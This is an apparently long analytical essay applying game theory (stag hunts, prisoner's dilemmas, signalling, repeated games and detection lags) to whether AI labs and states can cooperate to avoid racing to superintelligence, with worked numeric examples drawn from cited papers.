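Whether the danger deters a lab from racing alone depends on where the danger comes from. If superintelligence is hard to control however slowly a lab builds it, the danger deters even a lone racer. If most of the danger comes from haste, a lab with no one chasing it may think it can win safely.

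### Cooperation between states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of those who want the US to race to superintelligence, but argue that these are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could overpower any army, a rival with nuclear weapons might go to war to stop a country from building it. Losing control of such a system would threaten the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who ran it could overpower their own government, so winning the race might end American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

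The printed payoff table does not show a stag hunt. On the usual reading, in which the row player's payoff comes first, a state gets 2 for cooperating alone and 0 for defecting against a cooperator. With R = 10 and P = 1, cooperating is dominant and requires no trust. The intended values were evidently T = 2 and S = 0, which give a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/9, or 11%.

A threshold this low would support their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has stopped, and that inspectors would catch a secret project 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the state's trust rises to 52%. That would be enough in the LessWrong model with D = 9W and q = 20%, where the threshold is 44%. At q = 15% the threshold is 63%, so the inspectors would have to catch about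 three in four secret projects.

Katzke and Futerman think the prospects for inspection are good, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could see. They expect political will to be the bigger obstacle.

The threshold is only 11% because they assume that stopping alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If S, the payoff for stopping alone, were −7 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 50%. This is a serious problem for their argument, because they also assume that states put survival first and consider domination by an enemy as bad as extinction.

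One of their examples shows how demanding this can be. The US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either domination or disaster. The US therefore builds it. Given the 10% risk of losing control, the US would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

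Katzke and Futerman also suggest that states might need only to show each other that they are rational. But in a stag hunt, a rational state races if it expects its rival to race, and the rival may reason the same way. Van Damme and Carlsson found that slight uncertainty about the payoffs can be enough to make rational players defect.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by adjusting a prisoner's dilemma in three steps. It starts with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. It lowers P to 1 because a mutual race would increase several risks, including nuclear war, and leave too little time for laws and institutions to adapt. Racing would also make much safety research less useful, since a test that reveals a dangerous system does little good if competition keeps everyone from stopping.

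Next, the paper lowers T to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Rivals could steal the leading model, copy much of what it can do or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not be enough to dominate them. T now equals R, so a country that is certain its rival will cooperate is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Only the last step, which raises R to 5, produces a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the rival cooperates is above one third.

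According to the paper, only the order of its numbers matters, so this figure matters little. But the order depends heavily on the last step. Several of the risks that lower P would also threaten a country that raced alone. Counting them would give the same result more directly, by lowering T below R without changing the value of cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead of the other. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, while one that pauses takes no risk but moves more slowly. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and everything then depends on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and the cost of losing control. Four "worlds" can result:

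| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and races otherwise |
| Subversion | The leader pauses but the state behind it races |
| Preemption | Both race |

For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the Trust world between disaster costs of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. The trust threshold implied by the payoffs falls from 79% at a disaster cost of 2 to 48% at 3 and 20% at 5.

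Doubling the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 on the paper's scale lowers the Trust world's range to about 0.8 to 2.2. A racing state is then less confident that its extra speed will win the race, so less danger is enough to make it pause.

A clear lead can prevent cooperation. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With little uncertainty and a disaster cost of 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state races whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. No amount of trust would persuade it to pause, whereas enough trust would lead two evenly matched states to pause.

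In this model, "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. An evenly matched state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first and doing so safely. Pausing against a racing rival is therefore worthwhile if a disaster would be harmful enough, whereas in the LessWrong model it is worthwhile only if disaster is certain. So the results support slow, careful development better than they support the complete moratorium that Roussel and colleagues set out to defend.

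### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster does not deter racers, however bad it would be. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both suffer equally if it is unsafe.

Suppose that deploying costs 4, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 100. The expected loss from disaster is then 20 for both the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two roles. Being first is better if 80% of the prize is worth more than 4, so the prize must be above 5.

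The leader's expected payoff is positive only if the prize is above 30. Between 5 and 30, each player deploys to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the region stretches from 5 to 55. A worse disaster leaves the players just as eager to deploy and makes it more likely that they will regret it. (One of Tan's propositions has a subtraction the wrong way round, but the algebra supports this conclusion.)

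The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model. If the rival races, the expected loss qD appears in the lab's payoff whether the lab races or pauses, so the danger gives it no reason to pause. The danger affects the lab's choice only if the rival might pause, because then the lab could prevent the disaster by pausing too.

Tan gives much the same explanation for the difference from the RAND model. Abraham and colleagues look at countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan looks at players already in one, who assume their opponent will speed up. Tan's players therefore have p close to zero, which is too low for cooperation to be the better choice in any stag hunt. In both models, then, a lab that is sure its rival will race should race too.

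Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they don't change the payoffs. This objection would be decisive in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt an agreement only has to raise each side's trust above the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. It argues that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

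Monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's account. A lab that knew its rival was years away from deploying could safely wait, but one that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore suggests sharing the prize as well, for example through a "windfall clause" committing the winner to give away part of its gains. In the example above, the loser would need a share of about 45% for the players to wait as long as a planner concerned with both their interests would want, and the players would have to believe that the winner would pay.

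The danger no longer cancels out if each lab thinks its own work is safer. Suppose a lab gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%. Letting the rival go first raises the expected loss from disaster from 20 to 30, so being first is worth an extra 10. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the lab would go first even if the prize were worthless. The worse the disaster, the stronger this motive, so the labs most worried about AI could be the most eager to race. Tan says Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all justified their companies' work in similar terms.

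### Whose estimates count

A lab acts on its own estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is wrong. When its rival pauses, the lab is deciding whether to build the system itself, so the relevant q is its estimate of the risk from its own work. Suppose D = 9W and each of two labs puts its own risk at 8% and its rival's at 20%. The average is 14%, well above the 10% crossover. But each lab thinks racing against a paused rival would be worth 0.2W, so both are in a prisoner's dilemma.

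The LessWrong post argues that the heads of most Western labs take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to be possible. It reports that Amodei and Musk have put the probability of disaster at 10% or more, while Altman has called the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said it is probably "non-negligible". These statements support the argument less than they seem to. With q = 10%, disaster must be more than nine times as bad as winning is good for the game to be a stag hunt, and 18 times as bad for a 50% chance that the other lab cooperates to justify cooperating. A lab that considers the risk "not zero" could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

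Two labs' risk estimates can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold between the two games. Suppose D = 9W, and one lab puts the risk at 5% for both of them while the other puts it at 20%. The less worried lab will race whatever its rival does. The more worried lab needs 44% trust to pause, but if it knows its rival's estimate, its trust is zero and it races too. By their own estimates, the race leaves the more worried lab 1.8W worse off than a mutual pause would, and the less worried lab 0.45W worse off.

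Evidence that the risk is above 10% might lead the less worried lab to pause, but reassurance about its rival's intentions would not. That lab would gain 0.5W by racing while its rival paused, so an expected penalty for racing of more than 0.5W might also work. More evidence of danger can therefore produce cooperation in these models, even though it has no effect in Tan's. But the evidence has to persuade the least worried lab that its own system is dangerous too.

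Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving in this direction. They point to the open letters of 2023, polls in which most Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not how governments or labs weigh the danger against winning. They also say that room for a moratorium currently seems limited.

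How much leaders want to win is even harder to establish. According to the post, disaster is plausibly 99 times as bad as winning is good, since disaster probably means extinction. A commenter objected that someone who cares about the very long run might think winning is as good as disaster is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future. Most leaders probably don't think this way. But the same commenter noted that a leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save their own life, and so might see a pause as a death sentence. If that made disaster only twice as bad as winning was good, the crossover would be at 33%.

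Most of these models are about states, and some of their payoffs do not apply to firms. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. A state that loses the race may lose its independence, but a lab that loses to another American lab still has legal protection, and its staff can find jobs elsewhere. If losing costs a lab only 0.2W, with D = 9W and q = 20%, the trust it needs falls from 44% to 32%. The crossover stays at 10%. But if the lab thinks the risk is below about 4%, the game becomes a deadlock, in which the lab prefers an open race to a mutual pause.

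Extinction would kill a lab's owners and staff along with everyone else, but a smaller disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, might harm the public far more than the lab responsible, which can lose no more than it owns. If the most a lab could lose was about as much as it stood to win, it would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone only if it saw at least a 50% chance of disaster. The argument from shared danger is therefore much stronger for labs that take extinction seriously than for labs that expect only smaller disasters.

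## Doubts about a rival's motives and about its doubts

A lab that prefers to be careful when its rival is careful may still race, because it cannot see what the rival wants. The rival's payoffs may be those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Even a rival with stag hunt payoffs will cooperate only if it trusts the lab enough, and it cannot see the lab's payoffs either.

Both doubts lower p. Suppose a lab is 80% sure that its rival would rather cooperate with a cooperator than race against one. If it thinks only 60% of such rivals would trust it enough to cooperate, then p is 48%. That is below the 50% threshold in the stag hunt with T = 2, so the lab races even though it is fairly confident of its rival's good intentions.

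Voicing doubt about a rival can make the rival less likely to cooperate. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a hunter who says he suspects the others of unreliability gives them a reason to think he will leave his post. That makes them more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too. Askell and colleagues warn of similar spirals between AI companies and think that adversarial talk about AI development could be self-fulfilling.

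### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players could end up in a fight this way. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar, and both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is about to, and so on. Schelling looked for a "multiplier" by which such fears would turn a small chance of violence into a large one.

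There is none in the simplest case of the analysis in Schelling (1980). Two countries each get 1 if there is no war and 0 if both attack. A country that attacks by surprise gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one half. Each country also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake, and both countries know both chances.

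If each chance is 20%, neither country attacks on purpose, and the danger stays at the original 20% on each side. If each chance is 80%, both attack. If one country's chance is 80% and the other's is 20%, the country with the 20% chance attacks in self-defence, and the other foresees this and attacks too. In each case, either the basic risk alone is enough to make someone attack, or both countries can see that it isn't and have nothing further to fear, so the fears never build on each other gradually.

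Schelling gets a spiral only by changing the assumptions, for example by letting people act from nervousness instead of calculation. Suppose each lab's chance of defecting is 5% plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances then settle at 10%. If each lab adds nine tenths of its rival's chance instead of half, they settle at 50%, although the original risk is still 5%. A group that votes can behave the same way if its members need different amounts of trust and the result depends partly on which members vote. Labs with divided boards and staff may be like this.

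A faulty warning system can produce a spiral even between calm and rational players. A country that fears an attack will act on weaker evidence of one, so it is more likely to strike on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and also acts on weaker evidence. Schelling finds that each side ends up with a more sensitive alarm than would be best for both.

Labs face a similar choice when they decide how much evidence they need that a rival has secretly sped up before they speed up too. Agreeing to wait for stronger evidence would help both labs, but such an agreement is hard to check, because a rival can inspect a lab's monitoring system but not how long its managers would wait for that evidence.

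### How cooperation unravels

Schelling's simple case assumes that both sides know the basic risks and each other's payoffs. If labs have different trust thresholds and each knows only its own, a modest risk can destroy all cooperation.

In a hypothetical example, each lab in a large group is paired at random with one other. One lab in five always races. The rest cooperate if they trust their rival enough, and the level of trust they require is spread evenly from 50% to 100%. Every lab knows these proportions, but not which kind of rival it will face.

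Up to 80% of the labs could cooperate, but any of these with a threshold above 80% will not, even if all the others do. Two fifths of them have thresholds this high, so the share that could cooperate falls to 48%. That is below the threshold of every remaining lab, so none of them cooperates.

In 64% of the pairs, neither lab always races, and both would have cooperated if each had been certain that the other would. A lab with a threshold of 55% would have accepted the one-in-five risk of meeting a racer, but it defects because it expects more cautious labs to defect, and they defect because they might meet a racer.

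Removing most of the racers would not save cooperation here. Even if only one lab in a hundred always raced, the share willing to cooperate would fall from 99% to 97%, 93%, 85%, 70% and 40%, and then to zero. Lowering the thresholds would work better. If they were spread from 30% to 80% and one lab in five still always raced, the other four fifths could all cooperate. They would have to expect one another to cooperate, though, because if every lab expected defection, they would all defect.

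In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström proved a more general result about two countries deciding whether to acquire new weapons. Each country almost certainly prefers that neither acquires them, but there is a small chance that it wants them whatever the other does. They showed that under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium. A lab therefore cannot conclude that cooperation is safe just because most of its rivals are probably well-meaning.

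### Private estimates and public evidence

The same kind of unravelling explains van Damme and Carlsson's result that small private errors about the payoffs lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the MIT lectures *Global Games*, Yildiz uses a simple example to show when it holds.

Two partners decide whether to invest in a project. Investing pays x if the other partner also invests and x − 1 if not, while staying out pays 0. A partner therefore invests only if their trust, the probability they assign to the other investing, is at least 1 − x. Each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of x and invests if it is above some cutoff. A partner whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff thinks there is an even chance that the other's is higher, so their trust is one half and the cutoff is also one half.

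This argument weakens if the partners also share public evidence. Suppose everyone can see evidence that x is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the private estimates have an error of only 0.01, Yildiz's formulas give a single cutoff of one half. If the error is 0.05, there are two further stable cutoffs. The partners might invest whenever their best estimate of x is above about 0.05, which is almost always, or only when it is above about 0.95, which is almost never. With less accurate private estimates, they give the public evidence more weight, and each can roughly infer from it what the other believes.

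Labs share a lot of evidence, including published research, test results and reports of accidents, so they may not inevitably end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Much then depends on what they expect of one another. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation may not begin until it is common knowledge that the parties share a concern, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If ten labs each privately tell a regulator that they fear an accident, their concern is not yet common knowledge, but saying so at the same public meeting lets each see that the others have heard. Public evidence can also spread pessimism, and a well-publicised breach might convince every lab that the others were about to race.

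### Precautions that look like threats

A rival's actions may not reveal its motives, because careful and aggressive labs often do the same things. Jervis describes a "security dilemma" between states, in which many steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. People can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. Britain between the world wars, however, needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

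Computing power is a similar case. A lab that has agreed to slow down may buy more chips so that it can catch up if its rival cheats, but the same chips would also let it pull ahead if the rival kept its word. The rival sees the purchase but not the motive, and may buy more chips too.

Good intentions can also change. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content now may not be later. A lab that trusts its rival's chief executive has to consider that the board may replace them or investors may demand faster growth.

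Sometimes people do not even consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building, but it compared only what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did and if both did, leaving out the possibility that neither would.

Jervis thinks fear of exploitation is the main driver of the dilemma. A player that can survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a fairly relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island and politically stable. Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to intervene early. By the same reasoning, a lab with enough money and customers to survive falling a few months behind can wait for clear evidence that its rival has broken an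 agreement, while a lab close to bankruptcy may have to act on a rumour.

This kind of security helps only if it doesn't let a lab dominate the others. If a lab is safe because it is far ahead, its rivals may trust it less. Jervis thinks the best situation is one in which each side can survive being cheated but would lose a lot if cooperation broke down permanently.

### Why promises may carry no information

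Aumann argued that asking a rival what it intends cannot settle doubts about its motives when T is above P. A lab that means to race also wants a cautious rival, so it has as much reason to promise cooperation as an honest lab does. If T were 0.5 in the stag hunt instead of 2, a lab that meant to race would prefer its rival to race too, so a promise to cooperate would be believable.

A promise can be sincere even if this objection is right. If a lab with stag hunt payoffs expects its rival to believe its promise, it will want to keep it, because cooperating gets it 3 and racing only 2. But the rival can't tell from the promise whether it is dealing with this lab, one that has already decided to race, or one with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If a lab was 40% sure that its rival would cooperate, it could reasonably still be 40% sure after hearing the rival's promise.

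Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still be useful. In their arms-race model, every country would rather face an unarmed opponent, so Aumann's condition holds. But if the chance that a country is determined to arm is small enough, there is an equilibrium with free, non-binding messages in which an arms race is very unlikely. Talk therefore seems most promising when a rival is unlikely to be determined to race and the main problem is each side's fear that the other will race out of fear. It is much less promising when a lab has good reason to think its rival wants to race.

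### Signals that an untrustworthy lab would not send

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's models, trust is the probability that the other player would rather return cooperation than exploit it, so it concerns the rival's payoffs and not its next move. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other by taking risks for mutual cooperation, if they are more willing to take those risks than untrustworthy players are.

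Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out and tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. When multiplied by three, their payoffs for a trustworthy player match the stag hunt above, with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. An untrustworthy player has the same payoffs with T and R swapped, which makes defecting dominant. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a number a, which can be less than or greater than 1.

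Suppose two trustworthy labs each think there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, both would race, because they would need a chance of one half to cooperate. With two rounds, a lab can use the first to test the other. If trustworthy labs cooperate in the first round and untrustworthy ones don't, cooperating lowers a trustworthy lab's expected payoff in that round by a/3. But it also gives the lab a one-in-three chance of getting 3 instead of 1 in the second round, which raises its expected payoff by 2/3. The lab therefore cooperates in the first round if a is below 2.

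An untrustworthy lab could cooperate in the first round to deceive its rival, then race in the second. The chance to do so is also worth 2/3 to it, but the deception lowers its first-round payoff by a instead of a/3, because it gives up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival in that round. It therefore pretends only if a is below 2/3. If a is between 2/3 and 2, only a trustworthy lab cooperates in the first round, and two trustworthy labs can then cooperate fully in the second.

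Political scientists known as offensive realists have objected that a suitable test rarely exists. They argue that when states distrust each other, a gesture that would prove good intentions is too dangerous even for a well-meaning state, while a hostile state would make a safe gesture too. Kydd answers that some range of stakes always works, however low the initial trust. This is true in the model, but the same calculation for other levels of trust shows that the range becomes very narrow when trust is low.

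| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | First-round stakes that work, as a multiple of the second round's |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.80 to 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 to 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 to 0.25 |

At 10% trust, a first step worth 15% of the full agreement would prove nothing about a lab's motives, and one worth 30% would be too risky to take. Labs that could only roughly estimate each other's payoffs might easily choose a step that is too small or too large.

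Yoder and Haynes's experiment suggests that this is a practical problem. They had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game repeatedly with changing partners, stakes and levels of trust. As Kydd predicted, a cooperative signal was better evidence of trustworthiness when the first-round stakes were higher. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

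But the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. When they started with a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. So low initial trust did lasting damage, which it need not do in Kydd's theory. AI lab leaders have more time and better advice than the students in the experiment. Unlike the students, they also don't know the exact odds that a rival is trustworthy.

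The model also helps to separate useful gestures from merely expensive ones. A large donation to safety research costs a trustworthy and an untrustworthy lab the same. If being believed would raise a trustworthy lab's payoff from 1 to 3, it would spend up to 2 on the donation. An untrustworthy lab with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, where T = 5, would gain 4 by deceiving its rival, so it would spend even more, and the donation would not be evidence of good intentions.

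Suppose letting in outside inspectors lowers every lab's payoff by 0.5 because of the staff time involved, and a lab with a secret project loses another 4 because the inspectors would expose it. Then only a lab with nothing to hide will agree. Askell and colleagues suggest other forms of openness, such as explaining decisions about releases and opening individual systems to detailed scrutiny. They recommend increasing openness gradually, so that no single step offers a large reward for cheating. Kydd's model implies that the steps can also be too small, because a step that an untrustworthy lab can take with almost no loss won't build trust.

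A lab can also make itself less able to profit from defecting. Schelling draws an analogy to two wary business partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. A lab might similarly pay for its rival to monitor it, or place some of its chips under joint control. This lowers T, and a rival that can see the change has less to fear, whatever it thinks of the lab's character.

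### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Openness about motives usually helps cooperation, but openness about capabilities may not. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting what it gave up. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and about their own.

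A two-lab case shows how this can happen. Each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its system won't cause a disaster. A lab that loses the race gets nothing. If both capabilities are public, the stronger lab can still win with a level of safety equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.1, its system has only a 10% chance of being safe, but with a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

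If each lab knows only its own capability, it does best to choose a level of safety equal to half of that capability. The winner's system then causes a disaster 33% of the time on average, compared with 42% when capabilities are public. Publishing capabilities makes close races much more dangerous and uneven races safer, but a lead above 1 brings no further safety because the leader is already as safe as it can be. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, no lead could exceed 1, and the average danger would be the same either way.

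The harm therefore comes from labs discovering that they are nearly level, but a lab that learns it has a long lead may feel able to slow down.

Inspectors who check whether a lab is keeping to an agreed pace will probably also learn how advanced its models are. They could report only whether the lab was complying, which would raise its rivals' trust without telling them how close the race was. Some information would still leak. For example, a report that a lab had broken a limit on model size would reveal that it could build models above that limit.

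## How repetition changes the trust required

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a lab does better by defecting no matter how much it trusts its rival. But labs deal with each other for years, and if one cuts its safety tests, the other may retaliate months later by cutting its own. The prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile even for two labs that would exploit each other if they played only once.

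In the simplest form of retaliation, called grim trigger, a lab cooperates until its rival defects, then defects in every later round. A round could be the time between two major releases, provided each lab learns what the other did before the next round begins.

### How much the future has to count

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a lab gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. A payoff two rounds away has a weight of δ², and so on. In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a lab facing a permanent retaliator gets 3 in every round if it cooperates, which is worth

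3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If it defects, it gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that δ must be at least one half. In general, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a lab gains in the round it cheats, and the bottom is how far its payoff falls once its rival retaliates. If T were 9 instead of 5, the gain from cheating would be 6 and δ would have to be at least 0.75.

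Economists use the same calculation to study price-fixing, where cooperation benefits firms but harms their customers. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, also finds a minimum discount factor of one half for two identical firms that share a market. If the discount factor δ reflected only the interest rate, interest would have to exceed 100% per round to bring it below one half. At 10% annual interest and four rounds a year, δ is about 0.98, so ordinary impatience is unlikely to stop labs from cooperating. The chance that the game ends matters much more. With a 10% chance that each round is the last, δ falls to 0.88.

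Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation must be in the interest of the firm that carries it out. This condition holds in the running example because defecting is the better reply to a defector. But a lab that thinks a two-sided race would be catastrophic may prefer to stay careful even after its rival has cheated. If the rival knows this, it can cheat without expecting retaliation, so a lab's worry about AI may make its threats less believable.

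Such a lab would need a way to retaliate without racing. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's ships. A lab might similarly stop sharing safety research with a lab that cheats, or try to win over its largest customers, while keeping its own tests in place.

### Why patience is not enough

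The condition on δ assumes that the rival is a permanent retaliator. A lab can't be sure of that, because the rival may intend to defect from the start. When δ = 0.75, the payoffs over the whole game are as follows.

| | Rival retaliates permanently | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab retaliates permanently** | 12 | 3 |
| **Lab always defects** | 8 | 4 |

The choice between permanent retaliation and always defecting is a stag hunt. Against a permanent retaliator, a lab gets 12 by adopting the same strategy and 8 by always defecting. Against a rival that always defects, it gets 3 by playing permanent retaliation and 4 by always defecting. Trust here means the probability that the rival is a permanent retaliator, and so will keep cooperating as long as the lab does. The trust threshold is (4 − 3) / [(4 − 3) + (12 − 8)], or 20%.

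For other discount factors, it is easier to use average payoffs per round, which are the totals multiplied by 1 − δ. Two permanent retaliators average 3 each, and two labs that always defect average 1. When the strategies meet, the retaliator averages δ, since it gets 0 once and 1 from then on, and the defector averages 5 − 4δ. Putting these four payoffs into the formula gives

p* = (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)

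| Discount factor | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At δ = 0.5, cooperation is barely possible, and a lab must be certain that its rival will cooperate. At δ = 0.9, it needs very little trust, because it loses only 1 in a single round if its trust is misplaced and can gain 2 in every later round if it isn't. Askell and colleagues say that repetition may make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. In this example, it does so once δ is above 0.5.

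The payoff for cooperating alone, S, affects the trust threshold but not the minimum discount factor. If a lab that paused alone received −9 in the round when its rival cheated, the threshold would be 71% at δ = 0.75 and 38% at δ = 0.9. Repetition therefore helps most with agreements where a single violation would do limited harm to the lab that complied.

The table leaves out every other strategy, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that there are infinitely many. They still find that this trust threshold helps explain how often people cooperate in experiments. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same threshold to measure how much players' doubts about each other hinder cooperation.

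### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation is one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the running example, a lab can guarantee itself 1 per round by defecting.

Two patient labs might therefore cooperate in every round and get 3 each. They might also take turns being careful and average 2.5 each. Taking turns requires a discount factor of only one quarter, because the lab whose turn it is to be careful could gain only 1 by refusing. One lab might also cheat in every fourth round while the other kept cooperating, giving them averages of 3.5 and 2.25. The second lab would tolerate this if it expected any protest to end cooperation altogether.

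Both labs might also defect forever, which is an equilibrium at every discount factor because a lab that expects its rival to defect in every round has no reason to cooperate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, conclude that folk theorems show cooperation is possible but do not predict that it will happen. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

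Labs that are in a long race and have a lot to lose could cooperate if each expected the other to, but this doesn't mean they will. Patience lowers the trust they need, but they still need a reason to trust each other, such as a public agreement or a record of kept promises.

### Slow detection

Retaliation is less of a deterrent if it comes late. Let k be the number of rounds in which a lab can cheat before its rival finds out and responds. So far k has been 1. With a longer detection lag, a cheat gets 5 for k rounds and 1 after that, an average of 5 − 4δᵏ. Cooperating is at least as good if

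δᵏ ≥ 1/2

At δ = 0.9, cooperation can survive a lag of six rounds, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. With a seventh round, this falls to 0.48 and cheating becomes the better strategy. At δ = 0.75, cooperation can survive a lag of at most two rounds.

The trust that a lab needs rises well before that limit, because a lab that trusts the wrong rival is exploited for longer. Replacing δ with δᵏ in the formula for the trust threshold gives these results for δ = 0.9:

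| Detection lag (rounds) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 6 | 79% |
| 7 | No level of trust is enough |

Cutting the lag from five rounds to two would lower the required trust from 53% to 13%, even if a lab learned nothing new about its rival's motives.

Infrequent decisions have much the same effect as slow detection. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between suppliers. Large, rare orders gave each supplier more to gain by undercutting the others and delayed any retaliation. A training run that takes a year and costs billions of dollars resembles a bulk order. Labs that wanted to cooperate could instead divide their commitments into smaller steps that rivals could check more often.

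A rival may also never notice that a lab has defected. When one firm secretly undercuts another in a stable market, the second firm sees its sales fall. But a lab that halves its safety testing may have no visible effect on its rivals' sales, and its models may look the same from outside until something goes wrong. Askell and colleagues expect the safety of AI systems to be hard to measure even for specialists.

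Detection doesn't have to be certain. If a cheating lab has the same chance of being caught in each round, cooperation can hold as long as that chance is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 11% at δ = 0.9, 33% at 0.75 and 67% at 0.6. Inspectors who would probably miss a violation in any given round could still deter patient labs. Labs can also hide their most advanced models, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that pacing is harder to sustain when internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment.

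### Mistaken accusations

Permanent retaliation works badly when labs make mistakes. If a lab breaks an agreement by accident, or its rival misreads a harmless decision as a breach, cooperation ends forever. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) attributes the strategy's weakness in games with errors to its lack of forgiveness.

The harm from false accusations is easy to calculate if each round has a fixed chance e of producing one that both labs can see. The chance that cooperation continues is then multiplied by 1 − e, so δ(1 − e) replaces δ in the formula for the trust threshold. If one round in five produces a false accusation and δ = 0.9, the threshold rises only from 6% to 24%. But cooperation lasts just five rounds on average, and two honest labs lose 64% of what they would have gained from cooperating without false accusations.

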